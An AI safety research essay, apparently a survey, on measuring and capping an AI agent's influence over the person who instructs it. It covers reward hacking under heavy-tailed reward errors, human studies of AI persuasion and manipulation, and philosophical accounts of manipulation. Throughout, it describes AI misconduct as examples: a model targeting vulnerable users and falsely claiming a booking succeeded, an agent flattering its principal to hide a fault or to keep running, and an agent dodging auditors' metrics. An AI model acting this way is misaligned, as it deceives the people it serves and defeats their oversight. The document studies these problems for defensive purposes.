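Normally distributed errors are easier to tolerate because very large ones almost never occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. It considers the usual way of training language models on human ratings, in which a learned reward stands in for what people want and a penalty or limit on Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps the trained model close to the original. The paper proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small divergence. If errors in the reward cause the heavy tail, that policy may be no more useful than the original model.

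The proof moves a little probability onto extreme outcomes. Suppose the original model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so it exceeds 1,000 in one case in a billion. A policy whose reward exceeds 1,000 in 1% of cases raises the average by at least 10, with a divergence of 0.22 bits. A policy whose reward exceeds a million in 0.001% of cases raises the average by at least as much, with a divergence of 0.0004 bits. If the probability fell as e^(−t) instead, either change would require a divergence of about 14 bits.

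Kwa and colleagues expected a cap on divergence to fail in a similar way. In their simple model, a capped system can make an exploit more extreme without adding divergence only if it uses the exploit less often or lets the true quality of its answers fall. When the measured reward is already large, letting quality fall reduces that reward less, so they thought it likely that the trained model would end up about as useful as the original. They also showed that errors with thin tails can still cause this failure if their size depends on the true value. In their example, the errors average zero at every true value, but they are large for mediocre options and absent for very good and very bad ones, so an optimiser that looks for the highest measured value ends up with mediocre options. An influence score that is accurate for plain messages and erratic for unusual ones would similarly lead an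 agent towards unusual messages.

A score based on total variation always lies between 0 and 1, so its errors cannot be heavy-tailed, but the consequences of an instruction have no such limit. If an agent raises the probability of a disastrous instruction from one in a billion to 1%, the total variation is 0.01 and the divergence is again 0.22 bits. The true fault report has a divergence of 0.79 bits, so any divergence cap that permits the report also permits this increase.

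Later work has replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence with measures that react more strongly to large changes in probability. One is the Rényi divergence, which for order 2 is

D₂(P ‖ Q) = log₂ Σ P(y)² / Q(y).

On this measure, the fault report scores 1.03 bits and the shift towards the disastrous instruction scores 16.6 bits, so a 2-bit cap would permit the report and block the shift. The flattering message scores 0.74 bits on either measure and would still pass.

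Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the gain in reward when extreme values become rare at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), for some θ above 0. This condition covers many heavy tails, but not the 1/t³ tail in the example above. Under it, the largest error among n options grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). Going from a thousand options to a million multiplies this bound by 1.4 if θ is 2, as for normal errors, and by 4 if θ is 1/2.

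They also trained a small language model on an artificially heavy-tailed reward. The model's score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under a Kullback–Leibler penalty, but rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties. The stronger model was only a proxy for human judgement, but the pattern recurred when the heavy tails came from nonsense text that exploited flaws in a reward model. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a related method by Laidlaw and colleagues, which penalises the χ² divergence between the situations and actions of the new policy and those of a trusted one. This divergence is closely related to the order-2 Rényi divergence.

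### Which errors a margin can cover

Random error is the easiest kind to cover, because repeated measurement reduces it. Averaging 16 independent readings cuts the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.025 and the margin for 1,000 drafts from 0.43 to 0.11.

Bias is an error that stays the same when someone repeats the measurement. If an overseer's estimates are 0.05 too high for every message, including the default, the bias does no harm because it cancels when the penalty subtracts one estimate from the other. Bias is dangerous when it depends on the message, for example if an overseer misses the effect of subtle flattery. A margin covers this only if the designer knows how large the bias can be for the messages the agent will actually choose. Accuracy on ordinary behaviour is a poor guide to this. The learned model of recommender users, for example, underestimated the most aggressive policy's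 effect by more than half.

A designer could search for the worst bias by training a second system to find messages whose influence the score underestimates. Kwa and colleagues ran a comparable search on a reward model, looking for text that earned abnormally high rewards. They found only small gains but could not rule out larger ones, because there were more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. Such a search can show that the margin is too small, but it can't show that the margin is large enough.

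No margin based on the score's past accuracy can account for a wrong causal model. Suppose an agent reassures its principal on every alarming day and stays silent on calm ones. On calm days the principal says "continue" with probability 0.6. On alarming days the probability is 0.6 with the reassurance but would be 0.2 without it. A score that compares instructions after reassurance with instructions after silence will be zero, because the probability is 0.6 in both cases, although the true effect is 0.4. More records of the same kind would only make that zero look more certain, and the score's predictions of the principal's instructions would still be accurate. Only withholding the reassurance on randomly chosen alarming days would reveal the error.

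## Experiments on people: how well influence can be measured now

Researchers have begun to run randomised experiments on people who talk to language models. Most of these experiments measure opinions, donations or small purchases rather than the instructions people give an AI agent, but they show roughly how large the effects are and how much a measurement depends on its baseline.

### Beliefs and actions after a conversation

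*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between a safe fund and a risky one, or a choice between two health supplements. They rated their view from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic and then rated it again.

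About a third of the participants learned from cards that they turned over on a screen. The rest chatted for at least five exchanges with a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund. In one version, the model was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent facts, and in the other, it was instructed to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. The cards were one-sided too, so the experiment measured how much more the model persuaded people than one-sided text did.

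The researchers counted a belief as flipped if a participant crossed the midpoint to the side the cards or the model favoured. They counted it as strengthened if someone who already leaned that way moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The percentages below come from the paper's counts.

| Topic and outcome | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
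|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Policy, flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Health, flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

The model told to manipulate had an influence of 0.30, measured by total variation, on investors who began on the other side, but only 0.09 on people choosing supplements who began on the other side. Effects on behaviour were smaller. In the finance task, 62% of participants staked a bonus on their chosen portfolio after talking to this version, compared with 52% after the cards. In the policy task, 40% signed a petition, compared with 34%. In the health task, the share who gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement barely changed.

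The use of manipulative tactics was a poor predictor of whether people changed their minds. In the policy conversations, a language model acting as judge found such tactics in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for them and in 8.8% when they did not, yet about the same number of people changed their minds under both sets of instructions. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely than others to change people's views, while those that maligned some group were more likely to. The judge was also unreliable in difficult cases, agreeing with human labels only 57% of the time on a set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged.

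Results from one country did not carry over well to another. Differences were significant in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's summary of the research, also cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

### How the baseline changes the result

The health results depend on the cards as much as on the model. The model told to manipulate strengthened 59% of beliefs about health and 49% of beliefs about finance. Yet its measured influence was only 0.01 in health, compared with 0.32 in finance, because the health cards worked much better than the finance cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found the health cards more convincing because they looked like reviews from other users, or that the model's safeguards on health topics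 may have made it less engaging. Their experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) allows a cleaner comparison because it tested the same model against two baselines. A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive than a 200-word message written by GPT-4o, an advantage of 41%. This implies that the conversation moved opinions by about 10 points compared with no persuasive conversation. A cap of 5 points would therefore forbid the conversation if the baseline were no persuasive conversation, but allow it if the baseline were the message.

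A human persuader is another possible baseline. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI moved people by 12.9 points and human persuaders by 7.3, a difference of 5.6 points. When the researchers recontacted participants in September 2026, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points and the human effect was no longer detectable. GPT-4o's effect lasted better in the 2025 study, where 36% to 42% remained after a month. A budget therefore has to specify when to measure influence. A principal often replies to an agent's report within minutes, so the next instruction may reflect the full immediate effect even if most of it later fades.

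Estimates of influence also depend on whether researchers measure attitudes or behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compares persuasive AI conversations with AI conversations about a neutral topic. Across models and persuasion strategies, the effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with the effects on behaviour. Conversations that taught people more changed their attitudes more, but did not change their behaviour correspondingly more. An auditor who surveyed a principal's opinions could therefore misjudge which agent had the most influence on the principal's instructions.

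### Predicting how far one person will move

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied everyday advice, using a dataset called PUPPET of conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the US and the UK. The conversations covered questions such as whether to start investing, and each person rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after five to ten exchanges. The assistant had a harmful hidden aim, a benign one or none. It could draw on a list of manipulative tactics when it had a hidden aim, and otherwise gave balanced pros and cons. Each kind of assistant came in two versions, one of which tailored its replies to the user's personality and values.

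Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points in either direction, but this figure does not measure manipulation. It compares each person's rating with their own earlier one, and it includes people who talked to a neutral assistant. No group rated a statement twice without a conversation in between, so nobody knows how far ratings would have moved anyway. Many of the movements also cancelled out, and the effect size that Shen and colleagues report implies a net shift of only about 3 points. The direction of the shifts is better evidence of influence, since users had roughly double the odds of moving towards the harmful belief when the assistant had a harmful aim.

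Shen and colleagues then tested whether software could estimate the size of these shifts from the text. They applied nine scores from earlier work on detecting manipulation and unethical persuasion. Eight had no significant correlation with the size of the shift, and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14.

Language models did better when asked to predict the user's second rating from the conversation and the first rating. Their predicted shifts correlated with the real ones at between 0.38 and 0.46. GPT-4o was the most accurate, with an average error of 14.3 points. Always predicting no change would have given an average error of 15.7, slightly better than Gemini 2.0 Flash at 15.9 and Llama 3.1 at 16.6. Adding details of the user's background and personality did not consistently help.

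Errors this large rule out a useful cap on individual shifts. Suppose a designer wants to be 95% sure that a conversation has moved a particular user by less than 30 points. If prediction errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 points, about what GPT-4o achieved, the safety margin alone must be 33 points, so even a conversation with a predicted shift of zero would fail.

The models did not reliably predict the average shift either. GPT-4o's predictions were 1.3 points too low on average and Llama's were 2.8 points too high, when the net shift was only about 3 points. DeepSeek V3.1 was almost exactly right, but its predictions were 1.2 points too low when it also received the users' profiles.

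### Real conversations without a control group

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had language models check the conversations for three risks: that users would come to believe something false, that they would leave moral judgements to the AI, and that they would let it make decisions or write messages that ought to express their own values.

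A severe risk of false belief appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind. These figures measure how often influence might do harm, not how much influence there was. If someone already believes the neighbours are spying on them and Claude agrees, the conversation may count as severe even if the person would have been just as convinced without it.

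Some users supplied a counterfactual themselves when they regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. They wrote things such as "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Using signs of this kind, Sharma and colleagues found that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. They consider these rates likely to be underestimates, because regret is measured against the user's own opinion of what they should have done, and researchers learn of it only if the user reports it in the same conversation. They found no cases of distorted moral judgement, but people whose values have changed may not see anything to complain about.

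Changes over time are also hard to interpret without a control group. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was new models, a different mix of users or a greater willingness to confide in an AI.

### What a group average leaves out

A randomised experiment solves this problem for groups but not for individuals, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the message. *What's the Harm?* (2022) points out that a change with no average effect can still leave a sizable group of people worse off.

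In DeepMind's health experiment, the cards strengthened 58% of beliefs and the model told to manipulate strengthened 59%. The choice between them may have made a difference to only 1% of people. But the percentages would be the same if 42% of people responded only to the model and 41% only to the cards, in which case the choice would have made a difference to 83%.

*Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) notes that such extremes arise only in unusual circumstances. *What's the Harm?* narrows the range by using what researchers know about people beforehand. For example, if 90% of older participants had strengthened their beliefs under each treatment, the choice of treatment could have changed the outcome for at most 20% of them. The result is still a range and does not identify which people are affected.

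### A system that picks its targets

Averages are least informative when a system influences only the people most susceptible to it. Williams and Carroll's model, playing a therapist, singled out the vulnerable 2% of its simulated users. Those users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they approved when it encouraged them to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. The model learned to identify them even when their descriptions did not mention gullibility. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were about the same as before training.

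Suppose an agent raises the chance of "continue" from 0.5 to 1 for 2% of principals and has no effect on the others. The average rises only from 0.50 to 0.51. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need two groups of about 39,000 people each, together nearly eight times DeepMind's whole sample. If the auditor could test susceptible people alone, 20 in each group would be plenty. But the agent may recognise them by cues the auditor has not thought of. It might help to look for users who receive unusual messages and then run a separate experiment on people like them.

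The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that real users may also reward harmful influence. Users gave a higher share of positive ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe risks, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when users had acted against their own values. Companies do not usually train on raw ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues also used 360 artificial prompts to test a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged risky replies.

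### Effects on later instructions

None of the DeepMind, PUPPET and Claude studies measured how a conversation changed a person's later instructions to the same system. Williams and Carroll came closer, though only with simulated users. In one setting, a user asked for a booking, the booking tool failed, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered problematic conversations out of the training data, the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which changed the request and left no failure to admit.

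A small laboratory study did measure how a machine's objection affected people's decisions to switch it off. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people interacted with a robot and could then choose whether to switch it off. For some participants the robot objected, and for the others it stayed silent. People were more likely to leave the robot on if it objected. The baseline is a silent robot, as in the fault example, but the study covers only one decision.

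A similar situation arises when a user says goodbye to a companion chatbot. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) collected 200 replies from each of six apps to farewell messages and sorted the manipulative ones into six types, including ignoring the farewell and implying that leaving would cause emotional harm. This kind of audit counts attempts at manipulation, and DeepMind's results suggest that such counts may be a poor guide to how many people change their minds.

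An experiment could measure influence on instructions directly by making each participant the principal of an agent working on a project with several checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the project would either have a fault or not. The experimenters would randomly give the participant the agent's own report, a plain report of all the relevant facts, or no report, and would then record the participant's next instruction. Participants' pay would depend on the quality of the finished work, so that they had a reason to judge the reports carefully.

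Comparing the agent's report with no report would measure the report's total influence on the instruction, while comparing it with the plain report would isolate the effect of what the agent chose to say and how it said it. The experimenters would have to analyse faulty and sound projects separately, because opposite effects on the two could cancel out in the average. If half of people would otherwise choose "continue", an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point change would require about 390 people for each of the six combinations of project and report, or roughly 2,300 in total.

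A second version could measure how long the influence lasts. The experimenters would randomise only the first report and give everyone plain reports after that, so any later difference between the groups' instructions would come from the first report or from decisions that followed it. Halfway through, they could tell some participants that a new agent had taken over. If the difference shrank among them, part of the effect probably came from trust in the original agent. At the end, the experimenters could ask participants to make choices about unrelated projects, to test whether their values had changed as well as their beliefs about this one.

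The same method could in principle be used on a single principal, by randomising which report that person receives at each checkpoint. But with 20 checkpoints, half with the agent's own report and half with the plain one, the estimated change in that person's chance of saying "continue" would have a margin of error of about 44 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 10 points would require nearly 400 checkpoints. Few projects have that many, and the principal's trust in the agent would probably change along the way.

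## Counsel and manipulation: whether a limit on amount can tell them apart

Even a perfect measurement of an agent's influence would not show whether the influence helped the principal. In the fault example, suppose the agent sends a milder flattering message than before, one that hides the fault and raises the chance of "continue" from 0.6 to 0.9. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from silence is

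0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.33 bits.

The true report scores 0.79 bits, so a cap of 0.5 bits blocks this warning but allows the flattery, as a cap on total variation can. A principal who has not heard of the fault already leans towards "continue", so flattery only has to push them a little further, while the warning has to change their mind. A cap on amount therefore favours messages that agree with what the principal already thinks.

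A better distance measure would not solve the problem either. Suppose the agent invents a fault in a second project, which has none, and the principal believes it. The chance of "stop" rises from 0.4 to 0.9, just as it does after the true report. Any measure that uses only these two distributions must give the false alarm and the true warning the same score. Telling them apart requires more information, such as whether the fault exists, what the principal wants or why the agent chose the message.

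### Why a formal line is hard to find

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that nobody has found a usable formal line between counsel and manipulation, and that there may not be one. People ordinarily draw the line by picturing a person's wants as starting inside that person, with no earlier cause. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and the person presses it, people trace the press back to Bob's will and call it manipulation. Byrnes thinks this picture is false because every want has earlier causes, including hormones, upbringing and conversations. A true remark from an adviser is as much a cause as a lie. People also call influence they like "counsel" and influence they dislike "manipulation".

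This matters for AI because a system that predicts people well would have little use for the idea of an uncaused choice. If its aversion to manipulation depended on that idea, the aversion might stop constraining its plans. Byrnes points out that people who are good at influencing others already tend to call it inspiration or charismatic leadership. An AI that wanted both a certain future and to respect social norms might gradually shift the norms towards that future while regarding its efforts as helpful counsel.

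Byrnes then reviews existing proposals. Limits on impact fail because counsel and manipulation both change people's goals, and both can have large consequences. Another proposal, "Vingean agency", identifies an agent as something whose results are easier to predict than its actions. An AI could brainwash someone into wanting paperclips, and that person would still be an agent in this sense if they made clever plans to get them. A third proposal is that an AI that learns to protect itself from manipulation might extend the same protection to people. Byrnes doubts this, since an AI with a fixed goal would guard the goal only because losing it would mean achieving less of it. People are still working out what they want, and a rule against changing their goals would not specify how the AI should treat that process.

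Another possible baseline is what a person would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. Counsel would move them towards that conclusion, and manipulation away from it. This handles the fault example correctly, because a principal with unlimited time would find the fault. Byrnes considers the idea worth pursuing but asks whether such reflection has a well-defined result, whether the person would stay sane, and whether an AI with this aim would accept correction now. Byrnes also has no idea how to train a brain-like AI to have such an abstract aim.

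Byrnes sees more merit in an AI that gives people relevant information but doesn't care what they end up wanting. This approach resembles the hard cuts that remove an agent's incentive to control its instructions. The objection is that such an AI would explain things badly, and Byrnes thinks the most important use of advanced AI is to discover unfamiliar truths and explain them to people. A good explainer notices that the listener is confused, works out why and tries another approach, which requires aiming at a result in the listener's mind. An indifferent agent might mention the fault in a technical appendix and do nothing when the principal misread it.

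Byrnes wants a concept precise enough to build into the motivation of a future brain-like AI and robust enough to withstand that AI's attempts to get around it. He makes no claim about language models. In the comments, John Wentworth gave a reason to think that a precise concept exists. A general intelligence probably solves problems by dividing them into smaller ones. A part working on one small problem could often do better by taking over the other parts, but a mind whose parts did this would not work. Capable minds must therefore contain some form of non-manipulation, though Wentworth admitted that we cannot tell from this argument what it is. Byrnes replied that human minds do not have such separate parts, and that people keep the larger goal in the background while they work on a detail.

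### Judging by the principal's own standards

Seth Herd agreed that Byrnes's problem was real but thought that people could solve it well enough by judging for themselves what counts as manipulation. The principal would tell the agent not to influence them in any way they would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases. Few principals would approve of an agent hiding a fault, so the flattering message would break this rule without anyone defining manipulation. In Herd's example, an AI that is fond of pink ponies admits that it has been describing possible futures in ways that make ponies look good. The principal can then allow or forbid this.

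Another commenter objected that the AI would search for methods that produced ponies without seeming manipulative to the principal. Someone reading a full description of what happened might call it severe manipulation, even though the principal noticed nothing wrong. The AI could also steer the principal away from asking the question that would reveal it. Herd replied that this objection assumes the AI would try to evade the principal's standard, whereas an AI that truly wanted to follow the instruction would use all its intelligence to keep to it. The two disagree mainly about whether training would produce such an AI.

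*The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) uses the example of a valet to show how easily a list of forbidden methods can miss ways of influencing someone. An ageing billionaire wants to look through the family photo albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews. He won't have time to see them all, so the valet can change the will by putting good pictures of one grandnephew on top. A representative selection would be better, but sometimes it is unclear what the selection should represent. If the billionaire asks what makes a charity good, the valet could stress low administrative costs, measured results or heart-rending stories, any of which would fit his vague values. Armstrong argues that if an AI could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour of conversation, no list of banned techniques would be complete. Designers would have to compare what people ended up believing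 and valuing with what they ought to believe and value, which requires knowing their true values.

Paul Christiano suggested in reply that the person should ask the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it answers "to get you to believe X", the person can tell it to stop. If it lies, related questions will probably expose an inconsistency unless the AI constructs an elaborate set of lies. Lying on that scale would be a far more blatant failure than a slanted explanation. This approach replaces the vague question of how much slant is too much with the sharper question of whether the AI is deceiving people about its aims.

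Armstrong answered that a manipulative valet could truthfully say he was helping with the will. Another commenter described an AI that is completely honest but has a biased understanding of moral philosophy. It offers to present the arguments for and against a value, answers every question, and convinces the person of something wrong. Christiano did not expect any AI to rule out moral error, and wanted it to affect people's values only in the ways they wished. The commenter worried that small errors could accumulate, because the AI would serve the person's current values and nothing would restore the original ones.

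### Honesty for beliefs, consent for values

Harms's distinction between plans and terminal values would stop an AI from changing what people ultimately care about, but it does not rule out the flattering message. A principal who reads the message still wants sound work but fails to learn that the work is unsound, so a further rule has to cover beliefs.

A commenter under Byrnes's post proposed such a pair of rules. When an AI affects someone's predictions, it need only describe honestly how it expects each option to turn out. To change the person's preferences, it needs explicit consent. If an AI could make someone enjoy salads more than burgers, the person might well agree, but would want the AI to ask first. The flattering message breaks the honesty rule, because an agent that knows about the fault doesn't expect the work to turn out as well as the message implies. The rule helps less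 with the photo albums, where every picture is genuine.

Another commenter thought the most promising solution was to forbid an AI from trying to influence people's beliefs except for certain permitted purposes. For example, it could help a company's staff understand the issues in writing rules for future AI models, but it should not choose its explanations to influence the rules. If it worried that the obvious reading of a rule would have bad results, it should explain the worry in a note rather than frame the discussion to get a different rule. A third commenter stated the idea more generally, saying that the AI should aim for people to understand the evidence fully but not for them to reach any particular conclusion. If they understood an argument and still dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI would not try further to persuade them.

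This partly answers Byrnes's objection to indifference. In the fault example, flattery, silence and the report each earned 6 points under the path-specific score. Suppose the designer adds 2 points if the principal can afterwards describe the true state of the work. The report now earns 8 points, and the other options remain at 6. The agent has a reason to explain the fault well and to correct a misreading, but it gains nothing from either instruction.

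Someone must still decide whether the principal has understood, which is hard if the agent knows things that no person does. One reader of Byrnes's post noted that someone excited about a true discovery and someone who believes a conspiracy theory can have the same wish to make others understand, and may be unable to tell which of the two they are. If an agent is mistaken, rewarding it for making its principal understand would make it better at spreading the mistake.

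### Changes that people can trust in advance

Some changes of mind are ones a person would trust before they happen. Abram Demski builds on this idea in *Legitimate Deliberation*, using a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. If people trust their own future opinions, their present belief should equal the average of the beliefs they expect to hold later:

P_now(fault) = E[P_later(fault)].

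Suppose 30% of projects have a fault and the principal knows this. If the agent always reports truthfully, the principal's belief in a fault rises to 1 on 30% of projects and falls to 0 on the rest, so it averages 0.3, the same as the actual rate. If the agent instead sends the same reassurance every time, and the principal then puts the chance of a fault at 0.05, the average is 0.05. A principal who knew the agent's habits in advance could see that the reassurance would mislead them. The honest agent moves the principal's belief by an average of 0.42, and the agent that always reassures moves it by only 0.25. Requiring the average belief to match the known rate would therefore allow the larger influence and rule out the smaller one, which a cap on the amount of influence cannot do.

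However, people should not trust all their future opinions. They forget what they had for lunch, and they form bad opinions when drunk. Demski calls a change of opinion legitimate if it deserves this kind of trust. Many people refuse heroin, though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they do not regard that change in their wants as legitimate. An AI that trusted every opinion its trainers might later express would have a reason to manipulate them into approving of the manipulation. If it instead treated feedback obtained by manipulation as illegitimate, it would learn nothing from such feedback and have no reason to seek it.

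Satisfying van Fraassen's equation does not rule out steering. The investors in Le Treust and Tomala's example satisfy it because they draw correct conclusions from the firm's recommendations, but the firm still steers them into approvals that leave them no better off.

Demski does not expect a simple formula for legitimacy. The post lists dozens of features that make reasoning more trustworthy, including valid logic, few assumptions and no motive to reach a particular conclusion. Demski warns that ruling out many forms of manipulation but missing some could easily be catastrophic, and advises against training an AI to maximise people's endorsement, since the AI would probably find flaws in how they decide what to endorse. Byrnes found "legitimate" a helpful word for a complicated set of wishes, but not the precise concept the argument needed.

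*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, proposes a test based on a person's many possible future selves. According to a commenter's tentative summary, the AI may take an action only if the person's long-term future selves approve of it on the whole. The test also counts the selves that would exist if the AI had acted differently, because a brainwashed self would approve of the brainwashing. All of the selves can ask factual questions of an AI that answers honestly, and the person decides how much weight each self gets.

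Suppose the AI could show someone an advertisement so persuasive that they would devote the world to making paperclips. Most of that person's possible future selves never see it. When those selves ask what happened to the one that did, they learn that the world filled up with paperclips, and they vote against showing the advertisement. The flattering message would fail in a similar way once the principal's other selves learned about the fault.

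The test gives less definite results when facts do not settle the matter. Suppose the AI can arrange a series of experiences that change how much a person cares about cats compared with dogs. The first shifts the balance by 1/2 in either direction, the next by 1/4, and so on. If both directions are equally likely each time, the future selves spread out evenly around the person's present view, so most ways of combining their votes leave that view unchanged. If there is instead only one powerful experience that moves people towards cats by 1, the result depends on how likely that experience is. With even odds, the average shift is 0.5. Someone must choose these odds, which has the same effect as choosing a baseline.

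The test also needs an AI that answers factual questions honestly. Christiano and colleagues set out to study how to get one, which is an open problem because a system that predicts what cameras will show may contain information about things the cameras miss. The commenter guessed that the proposal would give very bad results for extremely capable AIs if people could defer only to future humans, but thought it might work if they could defer to an already trustworthy AI.

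### Whether the outcome still depends on the person

One reply to Byrnes suggests a test that designers could quantify. If an AI wants pink ponies and can manipulate people, anyone can predict that its conversations will end in favour of pink ponies without knowing who it is talking to. If it gives counsel, the outcome depends on what the listener is like.

Suppose cautious and bold principals are equally common, and all face the same choice between "stop" and "continue". The mutual information between a principal's type and their instruction then measures how much the instruction depends on whether the principal is cautious or bold.

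| Situation | Cautious principal says "stop" | Bold principal says "stop" | Information between type and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.12 bits |
| After advice | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 bits |
| After steering | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 bits |

Instructions give more information about a principal's attitude to risk when advice helps both kinds of principal act on their own attitude, and none when steering makes them behave alike. Like Harms's measure of power, the test depends on whether people's instructions reflect what they are like.

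Good advice can also bring intelligent people to the same answer, as the commenter recognised, and sometimes it should. If the fault could kill someone, a clear warning might lead both types to say "stop" with probability 0.95, and the information would be zero, just as after steering. A designer could therefore also measure whether instructions depend on the facts. Suppose half of all projects have a dangerous fault. If everyone says "stop" with probability 0.9 when there is a fault and 0.1 when there isn't, the information between the fault and the instruction is 0.53 bits. If an agent makes everyone say "continue" regardless, that information is zero.

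The test also shares a weakness of Harms's measure, which did not penalise a slant that pushed both types equally towards "continue". If such a slant lowers each type's chance of saying "stop" after advice by 0.1, the information rises from 0.53 to 0.61 bits, because only cautious principals now say "stop". An agent that made cautious principals bold and bold ones cautious would score 0.53 bits, the same as one that gave good advice, so an auditor would have to check the direction of the dependence as well as its strength.

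A subtler agent can pass the test while keeping control of the outcome. The commenter imagined one that would be satisfied with either pink ponies or magenta mermaids, and that notices which the listener finds more appealing and manipulates them towards it. In the project, the agent might want above all to keep running. It could lead cautious principals to choose "continue with extra checks" with probability 0.9 and "continue and expand" with probability 0.1, and swap these probabilities for bold principals. The information is again 0.53 bits, but no principal chooses "stop".

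An auditor could expose this by counting both choices as "continue". Neither type would then ever say "stop", so the information would vanish. But the auditor would need to know that the agent cared only about continuing. With hundreds of possible instructions, the auditor could not check every way of grouping them, and the agent might prefer a group that nobody had thought to examine.

The commenter accepted that the test is about how the agent makes decisions, and that the same words can be counsel from one speaker and manipulation from another. For example, telling someone to play a slot machine that is said to pay extra jackpots is counsel if the speaker thinks it's a good idea, but manipulation if the speaker knows the player will run out of money before winning one.

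### Which accounts of manipulation admit degrees

Philosophers have also looked for the feature that separates manipulation from other influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, groups most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Manipulation can be limited by amount only if it comes in degrees, and the accounts differ on what those degrees would measure.

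If manipulation must bypass reason altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, most ordinary manipulation does not count and there is little to measure. A more plausible definition is that manipulation is influence the target is unaware of. The philosopher Alan Strudler describes one kind of manipulation as a chain of events that works only because the target does not know about it. This suggests measuring hidden influence by telling the principal what the agent did and seeing how much of the effect disappears. Suppose a principal who says "continue" with probability 0.9 after the flattering message would say it with probability 0.1 on learning what the message left out. The hidden influence is then 0.8 in total variation. For the true report it is close to zero, since the principal already knows everything relevant. A cap on hidden influence would therefore allow the true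 report and forbid the flattering message.

Such a cap would miss nagging and guilt trips, which people usually notice and often call manipulative. Some ways of influencing people without giving them reasons do not seem manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of dressing well for an interview and showing smokers graphic pictures of disease. A surgeon describing an operation must mention either its 90% survival rate or its 10% death rate first, even if she gives both, and the choice can affect the patient's decision. An agent has to make similar choices in every report, but that does not excuse exploiting them.

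On trickery accounts, a manipulator leads someone into a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention. The standard example is Iago, who fills Othello with unfounded suspicion. These states can be more or less faulty, so manipulation also comes in degrees on this account, but the degrees measure error rather than influence. If a principal assigns a probability of 0.3 to a defect that is real, a message that lowers the probability to 0.05 increases the error by 0.25, while a true report removes the error. Philosophers disagree about whether the state must actually be faulty or the manipulator must only believe that it is. On the second view, an AI with a sincere but mistaken belief cannot manipulate anyone by passing it on.

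A graded limit fits most naturally with accounts that treat manipulation as pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who tells a patient that refusing a drug would upset the doctor. The patient is not convinced but takes the drug to stay on good terms. They place such cases between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which is very hard to resist. An agent that sulked or slowed down whenever its principal said "stop" would fall somewhere on this scale, and a limit could restrict how difficult it made giving that instruction. But the flattering message exerts no pressure, so even a limit of zero would allow it.

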